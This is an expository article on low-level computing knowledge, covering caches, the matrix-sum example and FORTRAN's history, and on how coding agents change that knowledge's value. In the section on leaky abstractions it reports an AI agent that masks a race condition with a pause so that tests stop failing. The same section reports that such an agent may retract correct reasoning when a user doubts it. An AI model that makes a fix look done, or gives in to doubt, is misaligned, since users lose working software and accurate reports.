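# Low-level computing knowledge and the automation of programming

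## What low-level knowledge is and what coding agents now do

Low-level knowledge is an understanding of the layers of a computer system beneath the code that developers usually write: the processor and memory, the operating system, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the network, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do much of the arithmetic behind modern AI. Computer science degrees commonly teach some of it, but many developers go their whole careers without writing assembly, the notation closest to what the processor executes.

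A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until a task is done. Agents now write much of the code that developers used to write by hand, and people who build software disagree about how this affects the value of knowing the lower layers. In this dispute, "value" can mean how much the knowledge improves a developer's work or what employers pay for it. The two can differ, since a skill that improves every project earns no extra pay if most applicants have it.

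### The layers of a computer system

A developer writing an online shop's checkout page multiplies price by quantity with one line of code, which several layers of software and hardware carry out. The developer doesn't choose the circuit that does the multiplication. Programmers call a layer an abstraction if it lets them use what lies beneath it without dealing with the details. Programming languages and libraries of ready-made code are both abstractions.

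| Layer | What it does | What a developer may need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Carries out the user's task | What the program must do, and how much data it will meet |
| Language and libraries | Supply ready-made data structures and operations | How a structure lies in memory, and what a convenient one-line operation costs |
| Compiler | Translates source code into machine instructions and rearranges them for speed | Which rearrangements it may make, and which ways of writing block them |
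| Operating system | Shares the processor, memory, files and devices among programs | What it costs to start a thread, read a file or ask for memory |
| Processor | Executes instructions, several at once where it can | Which instructions have to wait for others |
| Caches and main memory | Hold the data, the fastest stores nearest the processor | How far apart in memory a program's successive reads lie |
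| GPU | Runs a small program, a GPU kernel, in parallel on many pieces of data | Whether the work splits into parallel pieces, and how long data takes to reach the GPU |

For much everyday software, a developer can ignore the lower rows. Sometimes, though, a hidden detail changes how fast a program runs or whether its output is right. Programmers call this a leaky abstraction.

Many such details concern memory. *Principles of Mechanical Sympathy* (Sanders, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Each processor core has its own registers, which hold the values it is working on, and two private caches, L1 and the larger, slower L2. All the cores share a still larger L3 cache. Main memory is an order of magnitude slower than L3. Data moves between the caches and main memory in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, often 64 bytes long. When a program needs a number that is not in a cache (a cache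 miss), the core has to fetch the whole line containing it from a slower store. Caches are designed on the assumption that programs will soon reuse data they used recently and will next read data stored nearby.

### A worked example: summing a matrix

Take a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in which every entry is an 8-byte floating-point number. The language C stores such a table row by row, as one long strip. Here are two ways to add up the entries:

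```c
/* by rows */
for (int r = 0; r < 10000; r++)
    for (int c = 0; c < 10000; c++)
        total += m[r][c];

/* by columns */
for (int c = 0; c < 10000; c++)
    for (int r = 0; r < 10000; r++)
        total += m[r][c];
```

The programs differ only in the order of two lines. They give the same total except for rounding error, because the computer rounds after each addition and the two orders produce different intermediate sums.

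The table has 100 million entries and fills 800 megabytes, far more than most processors' caches hold. A 64-byte cache line holds eight entries. When the program goes along a row, it misses on one entry, and the line that arrives also contains the next seven. That makes 12.5 million misses for the whole table. When the program goes down a column, the next entry is 80,000 bytes further along in memory, so every addition needs a different line. One full column touches 10,000 lines, or 640 kilobytes. If the cache can keep all of them until the program starts on the neighboring column, there are again 12.5 million misses. Otherwise, each line drops out of the cache before the program returns to it, and all 100 million additions miss.

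That last figure is a maximum. A typical L1 cache of a few dozen kilobytes is too small to reduce it, but an L2 cache of a megabyte or more may be big enough. Processors can also fetch data before the program requests it. Lecture slides from the University of Maine describe hardware that fetches the next line automatically, and other hardware that detects a constant stride between reads and fetches ahead along it. So neither count is a direct measure of waiting time.

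C compilers do not usually fix the slow version by swapping the loops, because that would change the rounding, and by default they keep floating-point additions in the order the developer wrote. Fortran stores matrices by columns, so the loop order that is slow in C is faster in Fortran.

Lecturers often use this pair of loops to teach caching. In slides from NYU, students have to say which of the two uses the cache better. PASSLab, using 4-byte numbers and 16-byte lines, gives miss rates of 25% by rows and 100% by columns. UT Austin's *Optimization II* gives the general rule that the miss rate along a row is the size of a number divided by the size of a line. For the example above, that is 8/64, or 12.5%.

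Measured times can be much closer together than the counts. In a blog post on hardware and programming, Ferreira timed the two orders on a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of integers and got 0.129 seconds by rows and 0.171 by columns, about a third longer. The matrix takes up only about 4 megabytes, so it may well fit in L2 or L3, in which case an L1 miss adds little time. The times also come to more than 100 nanoseconds per addition, far too long for an addition alone, so they probably include other work that narrows the gap. A developer who knew only the rule "go by rows" could not explain either the small difference or the long times.

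### Four senses of "knowing"

People who say developers should know the lower layers may mean different abilities. The simplest is recalling facts, for example that C stores matrices by rows or that a cache line is usually 64 bytes long.

Low-level knowledge also includes knowing how to write assembly, GPU kernels, and ordinary code shaped to fit the processor. In a small example from Ferreira, rewriting a loop that sums a list of 100 million numbers so that it adds four on each pass cut the time from 0.339 to 0.252 seconds. The new loop lets the processor do several independent additions at once, and it checks a quarter as often whether it has reached the end.

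Diagnosing a fault means working from a symptom down to its cause. A slow database request may call for a different kind of database or just an index, and a program that crashes at random may have leaked memory or have two threads interfering with each other. Sanders describes false sharing, a fault that nobody could find by reading the program's logic. Two cores write to two unrelated variables that happen to sit in the same cache line, and the hardware makes the cores take turns, so the program gets slower with every thread the developer adds. Padding the line with empty data, so that each variable has a line to itself, keeps the delay nearly constant.

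The last skill is judging whether a design suits the machine, often before any code exists to measure. Dantu writes in lecture slides that being able to look at code and sense how well it uses memory is a key skill for a professional programmer. Sanders's main example is a whole web service, which turns text into vectors with an AI model that can handle only one call at a time. In the obvious design, every request waits in line for the model. Sanders instead gives one thread sole use of the model and has it group whatever requests are waiting into a single call, a choice that needs no low-level code. If each batch has a fixed overhead of 100 microseconds, starting a batch as soon as any request is waiting gives a delay of 100 to 200 microseconds, compared with 200 to 400 for a design that waits on a timer.

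Programmers call this last ability mechanical sympathy. According to *Mechanical Sympathy* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, the phrase came from the racing driver Jackie Stewart, and the engineer Martin Thompson brought it into software. Thompson thought a rough understanding of the hardware was enough. Developers can also apply it in high-level languages. The entry cites LMAX, which processes millions of events per second on a single thread of Java, a language that hides most details of the hardware.

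The four abilities often go together, but a person can have one without the others. Someone may know the length of a cache line but not think to check the cache when a program runs slowly. Agents may also take over one ability and leave the rest to people, so whether a claim about the value of "low-level knowledge" holds depends on which ability it refers to.

### How a coding agent works

Early AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next line or function while the developer typed. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, an ordinary program that carries out actions for the model.

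*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

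The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns in the guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, that this step can lose detailed instructions from early in a session.

The guide gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result helps the agent choose the next step. Claude Code can run any command the developer could type, including compilers, debuggers and tools that measure speed, so it can work well below the application layer. An agent could time both versions of the matrix sum and keep the faster one. But both versions pass a test that checks only the total, so the agent may stop with the slower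 one unless something prompts it to measure speed.

A coding agent's performance depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, as well as on the model. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) traces results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In October 2023 no system solved more than about 2% of them. A group at Princeton then raised the rate to 12.5% by giving the same model better commands for navigating, editing and testing code. By April 2026 the best agent solved 78.4% of a filtered version of the benchmark. These results may not hold for low-level tasks, since SWE-bench consists mostly of bug fixes in a high-level language.

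### How far agents have spread

In the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Use of agents began later and grew faster. In the 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used agents daily at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% did in April 2026.

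JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found higher figures when it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts weekly use of agents at work at 90% and daily use at 68%. Part of the gap comes from who answered, since JetBrains counted only professional developers and weighted its sample to match the world's developer population, whereas Stack Overflow's April figure also covers executives, students and academics. Stack Overflow's yearly survey also relies on volunteers recruited mostly through the site's own pages and mailing list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

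Using an agent every day is compatible with writing most of one's code by hand, so the share of code is the more telling figure. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked about it directly:

- Agents wrote about 47% of the average developer's code in the previous month without help.
- Developers wrote about 38% with some AI assistance.
- They wrote about 27% entirely by hand.

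(The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Individual developers varied widely around the average. About 22% had agents write over 80% of their code, and senior developers did so more often than juniors.

The differences between languages are the most relevant to low-level knowledge. Developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code. Developers who use C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and much performance-critical software, were at the other end of the range and still wrote 38% of their code by hand. JetBrains does not explain the difference. Agents may be worse at C, but stricter rules for safety-critical code or developers' habits could also produce this pattern.

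The companies that build the models have gone furthest. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to the amended filing, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. In the third quarter, each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. This measures the volume of code, and the amount of useful software may not have grown as much.

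### What developers do instead

Developers who let agents write their code spend more of their time on specification, direction and review. A specification states exactly what a program must do, so that someone can check the program against it. In Bhati's account, the developer states the intent and an agent drafts the specification. Agents then propose designs and the developer picks one. Agents write the code, the developer reviews it, and a person approves the release. Teams divide the work into tasks that an agent can finish in minutes or hours, instead of planning in two-week blocks. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says in the company's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) that "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents."

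Settings partly determine how closely the developer supervises the agent. Claude Code can ask permission before every file edit and command, or only before some. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in a mode where a second program screens the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without consulting the developer. Anthropic's guide advises users to give context and direction and let the agent choose files and commands.

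Developers are more cautious about where they use agents. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who work with AI most often use it to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. Of all respondents, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Whether a person can easily verify code depends on what they know, and to verify the matrix sum a person has to know that there is something to check besides the total.

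Review is also slow. Bhati points out that if an agent can produce ten plausible changes an hour, the reviewer's attention limits how fast the work goes. Agents may also take over some of the direction from people. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led a quarter of the work of building its next models (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*).

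There are three competing views of how this change affects the value of low-level knowledge. The first is that the knowledge is losing value because agents increasingly do the work that used to require it. The second, which Ferreira holds and Boykis argues for in the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, is that it is gaining value because agents lack a feel for how software and machine fit together, and people have to supply it. The third is that the effect depends on which tasks agents automate, so the knowledge loses value where agents replace its use and gains value where it makes the remaining human work more productive.

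## The view that low-level knowledge is losing value

People who think low-level knowledge is losing value mostly cite the history of compilers. In the early 1950s programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers then took over that work, and writing assembly became a specialism. On this view, AI agents are now taking over the writing of source code in the same way, so the layers beneath it matter to even fewer people.

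### Hand coding and the doubts about FORTRAN

John Backus, who led IBM's FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine language or assembly. They had to fit each problem to an awkward machine, and much of their skill lay in exploiting what they knew about the problem and the machine. For example, Grace Hopper, who programmed the Harvard Mark I in the 1940s, says its built-in sine routine had to work for every angle. Her colleagues usually knew which angles a problem would produce, so they wrote their own routines for a narrower range.

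Programmers doubted that a machine could do this work. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), Backus describes them as a "priesthood" who believed that only they could write an efficient program. They had evidence for their doubts. Most of the larger "automatic programming" systems of the time let people write code for an imaginary computer that was easier to program. A program on the real machine imitated this computer, which made the machine five to ten times slower. Promoters also oversold these systems. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus calls the skepticism about his own plans "not really unreasonable".

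Backus proposed FORTRAN largely for financial reasons. The programmers at a computer center cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging together came to as much as three-quarters of the center's costs, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper.

The IBM 704, the machine FORTRAN was written for, made it harder for compiled code to compete with handwritten code. Earlier computers did floating-point arithmetic slowly, in software, so inefficiency elsewhere mattered less. Suppose each pass through a loop spends 10 units of time on arithmetic and 1 on managing the loop. A compiler that triples the time spent managing the loop lengthens the pass from 11 units to 13. The 704 did arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, so the arithmetic would take 1 unit and the same compiler would double the pass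 from 2 units to 4. Backus thought programmers might well reject FORTRAN if its code ran only half as fast as theirs.

His group therefore put most of its effort into the compiler. An assembly programmer stepping through a table would find each entry's address by adding a constant to the previous one, which avoids the multiplication needed to calculate it from scratch. The compiler analyzed each program's loops to find where it could do the same. It also had to manage the 704's three index registers, which kept track of positions in tables. It first wrote each program as if the machine had an unlimited number of index registers, then estimated which parts would run most often and fitted the program to the three real ones. The output was sometimes so different from the original program that the group thought it was a mistake until they studied it.

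*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a trial in which a programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, and the programmer traced the error to one statement and corrected it. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus time for debugging, and that the hand-coded version would not have run noticeably faster.

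Nobody wrote the hand-coded version, so the comparison rests on one person's estimate. Backus and colleagues themselves warned that an example chosen by a system's authors is seldom a good measure. They also put the reduction in coding time for the first FORTRAN programs at a factor of 4 to 20, but said it was hard to estimate accurately.

Backus gave better evidence a year later in *Automatic Programming* (1958), citing the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming company that kept careful records of its costs. Each debugged instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly, and users found that the programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. By then FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 machines whose owners could use it.

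At the 1978 conference, a former skeptic asked Backus why programmers had taken up FORTRAN so fast. Backus replied, "Mainly it was economics", according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*. George Ryckman of General Motors told the same meeting that FORTRAN had come to account for virtually all of the computing at the company's research laboratories.

### The assembly that survived

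Backus describes an extension, FORTRAN III, that let programmers mix IBM 704 instructions with their FORTRAN statements to do things the language could not express, such as testing a single bit.

Developers kept writing operating systems in assembly for longer than other software. According to Multicians, a website by people who worked on the Multics operating system, developers in the early 1960s wrote almost all operating systems in assembly because they thought compiled code was too inefficient. In 1973 Ritchie and Thompson, the creators of Unix, rewrote it from assembly into C. The new version was about a third larger, but they accepted this because it was much easier to understand and change, and because it did more.

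Thompson (1978) reported in *UNIX Implementation* that the kernel, the core of the system, still had about 1,000 lines of assembly alongside about 10,000 lines of C. Only 200 of the assembly lines were there for speed. The other 800 controlled the hardware in ways that C could not.

By 1978, the main reason to write assembly in Unix was to access the hardware, and speed was a minor one. Assembly's remaining uses today are similar. *VS Code Is the New Punch Card* (Akita, 2026) lists drivers (programs that operate a device), the code that starts a machine, and critical routines.

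Thompson's count shows how little assembly people still had to write, but not whether C programmers gained from understanding the processor. FORTRAN's early history suggests that such knowledge still helped programmers who no longer wrote assembly. The language was a leaky abstraction even in its 1954 specification, written before the compiler was built. According to Backus, the specification told programmers where to put parentheses so that the compiler would recognize a repeated calculation, and warned them that loops written without the DO statement would not get the best code.

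### Agents as "the new compilers"

In February 2026 the developer Steven Troughton-Smith wrote on Mastodon that agents "are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming". He ended the post with "We are all assembly programmers". *Read The Code (Sometimes)* (Fabisevich, 2026) reproduces the post. Troughton-Smith reasoned that developers do not generally audit what a compiler produces, so he expected them to stop reviewing code from language models too.

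Other programmers have made the same comparison. Stanley predicts that prompts will be to source code as source code is to binaries, the files of machine instructions that compilers produce. In *Writing Software in 2026*, Rettig (2026) calls prompts the next step on a staircase that began with machine code, but he finds that a prompt's wording still matters a great deal.

*Coding agents as the new compilers* (Dash, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Dash knew older programmers who at first checked the assembly their tools produced, but learned to trust the tools and stopped checking. He thinks teams may come to treat source code the same way, and accepts that demand for elegant Python may then shrink as demand for highly tuned assembly did, leaving a market "on the edges, in specific scenarios". If so, knowledge of caches and processors, which many Python programmers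 already do without, would be another layer further from the work.

Dash sees this as mixed news for programmers. In a later post, Dash (2026) says that language models take the drudgery out of coding but take the most human parts out of other creative work. He also warns against blaming every layoff on agents, saying that many companies use AI as a pretext for cuts their owners already wanted.

In *Agentic Coding*, Rizvi-Martel (2026) compares today's distrust of agents to the distrust of earlier abstractions. The history gives this comparison little support. The skeptics of 1954 were right that the automatic programming systems they knew were slow, and FORTRAN won programmers over by producing fast code at lower cost. Those skeptics underestimated FORTRAN, but that is no evidence that today's skeptics underestimate agents.

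The precedent also does not settle how much low-level knowledge will matter. Tim O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes the old skills in each wave of computing as "still useful but no longer essential". Akita accepts the analogy between agents and compilers but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that compilers ended only the need to write everything in assembly, and that agents end only the need to type code. He thinks programmers now need computer science more, because they have to judge whether an agent's code is good.

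### Knowledge that anyone can call up

A second argument for the view is that programming knowledge is becoming less scarce. Kyrylo, who has a computer science degree and more than 15 years of experience, writes in *Programming experience is no longer a moat* (2026) that he feels he no longer has much advantage over someone who has learned only React, a library for building web pages. Programmers used to learn slowly, by reading manuals, fixing compiler errors and working out why a program had broken. Now a beginner can paste an error into a model and get an explanation in seconds. Kyrylo thinks experts still start ahead, but beginners catch up much sooner.

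Kyrylo expects expertise to still help people notice subtly wrong code and know when passing tests are misleading. But he thinks people are no longer rewarded "merely for having acquired it the hard way". His claim is about value in the sense of what employers will pay.

One reader who disagreed with Kyrylo told him that models were already excellent at systems programming. They routinely produced complicated compiler tools for the reader on the first attempt, and had nearly done the same with hardware simulators when given a manual. Kyrylo replied that this supported his argument, because someone who needed the contents of ten manuals would no longer spend months reading them first.

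His reply rests on a more general economic argument about which knowledge is easiest to automate. A language model learns from text, so it can absorb much of what people have written down. When a program can check the answers, developers can also have the model attempt a task many times and reinforce whatever led to correct results. An agent at work gets the same kind of check when it runs and corrects its code. Knowledge that is both written down and testable should therefore be the first to stop being scarce.

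Much low-level knowledge meets both conditions. Chip makers publish what each instruction does, since otherwise few people could write compilers for their chips. A computer can check how long a program takes, how much memory it uses and whether it crashes. For the matrix sum, lecture slides state the rule about loop order, and a timer shows which version is faster. What customers want from a checkout page is harder to write down and test. If the argument is right, how long a subject takes to learn is a poor guide to how long knowing it will bring higher pay.

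C and C++ developers told JetBrains that they still write a large share of their code by hand. This is only weak evidence against this prediction, because it has other possible explanations.

A more serious difficulty is that some of what a developer needs to know is specific to one system. Akita imagines an agent writing a database query that fetches every row of a table. The query works on a developer's machine with 300 made-up rows, but in production it fetches a million, runs out of memory and slows everything that depends on it. The test that would expose the fault is easy to run, but someone has to know that the table will get that big, which isn't in any manual.

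### How far the compiler analogy holds

A compiler translates a language whose written rules define what a program means. It may rearrange the instructions as long as the meaning stays the same. Backus says the first FORTRAN compiler sometimes radically altered a programmer's expressions, "of course without changing their meaning".

No such rules apply to a prompt. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the matrix sum faster. The agent might swap the loops, which C compilers usually will not do. It might divide the matrix among several threads, or store the numbers in 4 bytes instead of 8 so that twice as many fit in a cache line. All of these are reasonable readings of "faster", and they can produce slightly different totals. Von Csefalvay complains in *A little less conversation* that with agents that consist of long chains of prompts, "you can't even guarantee you will be understood".

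Developers can make their prompts stricter. *Prompting to Programming*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how people add examples, reference data and fixed roles to get reliable results, until their prompts look like the programming languages they were supposed to replace. The developer then has to be nearly as exact as when writing code, which removes much of the convenience of prompting.

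Compilers are also repeatable. The same source code and settings normally give an equivalent program, so a team can keep the source and throw the binary away. The output of language models is usually partly random, and vendors keep replacing the models, so the same prompt may produce a different program next time. This is a problem for Stanley's prediction, because if a team kept only its prompts, any detail they left open might change with each rebuild.

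Compilers have bugs too, but their makers can fix them for everyone. After IBM released FORTRAN in April 1957, Backus and his group spent until late summer tracking down errors that customers reported, and sent corrections to every site. By contrast, a developer who corrects an agent's mistake in one program may see the agent repeat it in the next.

Supporters of this view reply that developers don't need the same program every time, only one that works. Dash proposes that a team write the specification, give the agents enough context and pay for redundant attempts, so that one failure does little harm. The team then enforces tests, and a named person carries out some of them and is accountable for them. Under these conditions, he argues, the people directing the work don't have to read the code. Matt Webb, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that agents working in a loop "grind problems into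 dust". Webb looks at lines of code less than ever and thinks about architecture more.

Fabisevich describes how he and his wife, Colleen, who has experience in financial modeling but cannot code, had Claude build a tool to show when they could retire. It never gave a date before 2040, even when they simulated winning the lottery. Colleen asked the model to list its assumptions, and one of the 15 was that the couple would not want to retire before 2040. They corrected the assumptions and kept testing against cases whose answers they knew, without ever looking at the code. As critics of the analogy would expect, the agent had wrongly filled in something a prompt left open. Checking the results was enough to find the error because at least one of them knew what sensible results looked like.

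Repeated attempts make it likely that some program will pass the tests, but they don't make that program more likely to be correct. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct program, which passes the tests, and a 5% chance of producing a wrong program that also passes. The other 65% fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%. But the chance that the accepted program is wrong is 5 in 35, or about 14%, however many attempts the team makes. Lowering that figure requires better tests, and someone has to think of what to test.

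Fabisevich does not use his method for everything. He still reads the code of Plinky, the app he makes his living from, and says he would not want to fly in a plane whose software people had built on intuition. Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Programming*, says agentic programming differs from "vibe coding", in which people forget that the code exists, partly because developers look at the code. They often review it in detail, which few of them have ever done with a compiler's output.

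## The view that low-level knowledge is gaining value

People who think low-level knowledge is gaining value generally accept that agents will write most of the code. They focus on the work that remains: diagnosing failures, supervising agents, choosing between designs, and understanding a system well enough to change it. Their four main arguments are independent and do not all concern the same kind of knowledge. All four are about how much such knowledge improves a developer's work, which does not by itself show that employers will pay more for it.

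### Abstractions leak

The programmer Joel Spolsky made the first argument in his 2002 blog essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, where he wrote that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of IP, which may lose, garble or reorder the pieces of a message. TCP still delivers the message complete and in order by checking what arrives and resending missing pieces. A programmer can forget about IP until the network is overloaded. Then TCP still works, but everything becomes very slow, and the cause isn't in the program's own code.

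Spolsky also mentions loops like the two matrix sums, but he attributes the slowness to page faults rather than cache misses. An operating system manages memory in pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and may move pages to disk when main memory is full. A page fault occurs when a program needs one of those pages back, and fetching it takes far longer than a cache miss. In the 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, each step down a column lands on a new page, so one column touches 10,000 pages, or about 41 megabytes. On a computer with less free memory than that, every addition could cause a page fault. Knowledge of a particular leak can go out of date. Today's laptops have gigabytes of memory, so summing a matrix of this size no longer causes these page faults, though it still causes cache misses.

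Spolsky applied the law to tools that generate code. Microsoft's ASP.NET let a programmer attach an action to a link as easily as to a button. HTML had no way to submit a form from a link, so ASP.NET added a few lines of JavaScript to do it. The page failed if a visitor had switched JavaScript off, and a programmer who did not know about the added lines would not know why. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning."

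A coding agent adds another layer of this kind, in which the developer writes a request and the agent writes the source code. When the request leaves something open, such as the loop order in the matrix sum, the agent's choice can leak through. The older layers still leak too, because the agent's code runs on the same operating systems and processors as code written by people.

*Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, describes an AI agent's attempt to fix a program that was crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two threads acts first. The agent added a short pause, which can make the crash too rare to show up in tests but leaves the threads just as badly coordinated. When the user objected, the agent replied that its reasoning had been wrong. Russinovich and Hanselman warn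 that an agent may also retract correct reasoning when a user doubts it, so the user has to know which of them is right. In another exchange, a user had the agent add pauses to make a race condition appear more reliably for debugging.

*Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026*, a developer's blog post, gives another reason to expect leaks to be harder to handle with agents than with earlier abstractions. Earlier abstractions took over mechanical work such as managing memory, but according to the post, agents take over the reasoning that a developer needs when an abstraction leaks.

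An obvious objection is that agents can both write code and diagnose its faults. An agent can run a debugger, read the generated JavaScript or check how a database plans to run a query, and its model has learned from text about far more platforms than any one programmer has used. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and his team interviewed dozens of AI engineers. His article *The AI Engineering Skills Map In Detail — Using Coding Agents* (2026) describes a common workflow in which agents watch the logs of running systems, report problems, and propose and make improvements, while people only infrequently review the code itself.

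*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog post from the week of Spolsky's essay, offers another reply. It treats an abstraction as an idea, like a specification, which cannot fail. When something goes wrong, either the implementation does not match the abstraction or somebody picked the wrong abstraction. On this reading, the slow matrix sum met its specification, which should have included a time limit. An agent can test a time limit, and the developer who sets it does not need to know what a cache is. This works less well for the race condition, because a thousand passing test runs do not show that the two threads are safe.

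Spolsky's law implies that abstractions will keep leaking, but not that people will have to fix the leaks. The argument shows a gain in value only if agents leave enough faults for people to fix. If faults increase in proportion to code and a developer's output doubles, agents have to fix half of the faults to keep the number left to the developer constant. At the 45-fold increase in daily code per engineer that Anthropic reported, they would have to fix about 98%.

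### Supervision and lost practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined a similar problem in automated industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she writes that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

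An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. But an operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than normal.

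Knowledge for diagnosing faults fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that workers had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

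Bainbridge also doubted that people could supervise such systems well. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Developers who write code by hand get practice in diagnosis because their programs often fail. If an agent fixes the routine failures, the developer sees mainly the difficult ones and has had less practice at solving them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, surveyed more than 300 developers for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* and found that most had moved from writing their own code to instructing agents. Anthropic tests debugging in its experiment on learning because developers need that skill to catch faulty AI code. The company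 also reports that some of its staff worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticize code, while others say they now work on databases and user interfaces that they used to be afraid to touch. Agents may therefore give developers wider experience but less practice in any one area.

One limit of the comparison with plant operators is that developers are usually under less time pressure. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, but do worse when they have to hurry. A pilot may have seconds to act, while a developer reviewing a change can usually stop, read the documentation and run experiments. Bainbridge also recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and software teams can often do something similar by restoring the previous version. The comparison fits best when a live service fails,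 customers are waiting and the previous version has the same fault.

A more general reply is that the boundary between the agent's work and the developer's keeps moving. The operator Bainbridge described kept the tasks that designers could not automate, and those might stay the same for the life of a plant. A developer could spend two years learning to diagnose faults that agents then master in one year. If so, training for the hard cases is not worth the time unless those cases are very expensive. But Ng, who expects people to read less code, says that the usefulness of very long unsupervised runs has been exaggerated and that skilled intervention gives much better results.

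Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026* similarly advises new developers to use agents but regularly work at a lower layer, for example by setting up a server themselves, so that they know where to look when an agent cannot fix something.

Bainbridge also observed that when automation reduced a skilled job to monitoring, workers insisted on keeping their high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified. High salaries for developers with deep knowledge would therefore not prove that their work still depends on that knowledge.

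### Options a developer has never heard of

Ng published his own list of what developers should learn, *The AI Engineering Skills Map* (2026), in August. His team analyzed more than 10,000 job postings, interviewed experts, hiring managers and recruiters, and ran surveys. The list has four skills: building and deploying AI applications, software engineering fundamentals, using coding agents, and "shaping the build", which means deciding what the software should do.

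Ng argues that fundamentals matter because every design sacrifices some qualities for others, and beginners do not know these tradeoffs exist. In the follow-up letter *The AI Engineering Skills Map In Detail — Software Engineering Fundamentals* (2026), he lists speed, availability, consistency, reliability, maintainability, simplicity and cost. A beginner who has never heard of consistency will not tell a coding agent how much of it the program needs, so the agent decides without that information.

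Suppose an online shop keeps a copy of its stock figures close to the checkout page so that the page loads quickly. The copy may be a few seconds old, so two customers can both buy the last pair of shoes. Checking the central database for every order prevents this, but it slows the checkout and stops sales whenever the database is down. Either choice can be right, but a developer who asked only for "a fast checkout" has made it without noticing.

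Ng says that developers with a deep understanding "vastly outperform" those without it, but his letter gives no measurements, and his company sells courses in these skills. The argument does not depend on his survey, though, because an agent cannot act on a requirement that it has not been told about and cannot find in the files.

In *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, a blog post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, AI engineer Siddhartha Rai uses sorting to show how much can go unstated in a programming task. A current model can write quicksort, a standard sorting method, reasonably well. To be useful, it also needs information about which records to sort, which field to compare, where the data comes from and what format the next program expects. This information is often scattered across documents or known only to the people who designed the system.

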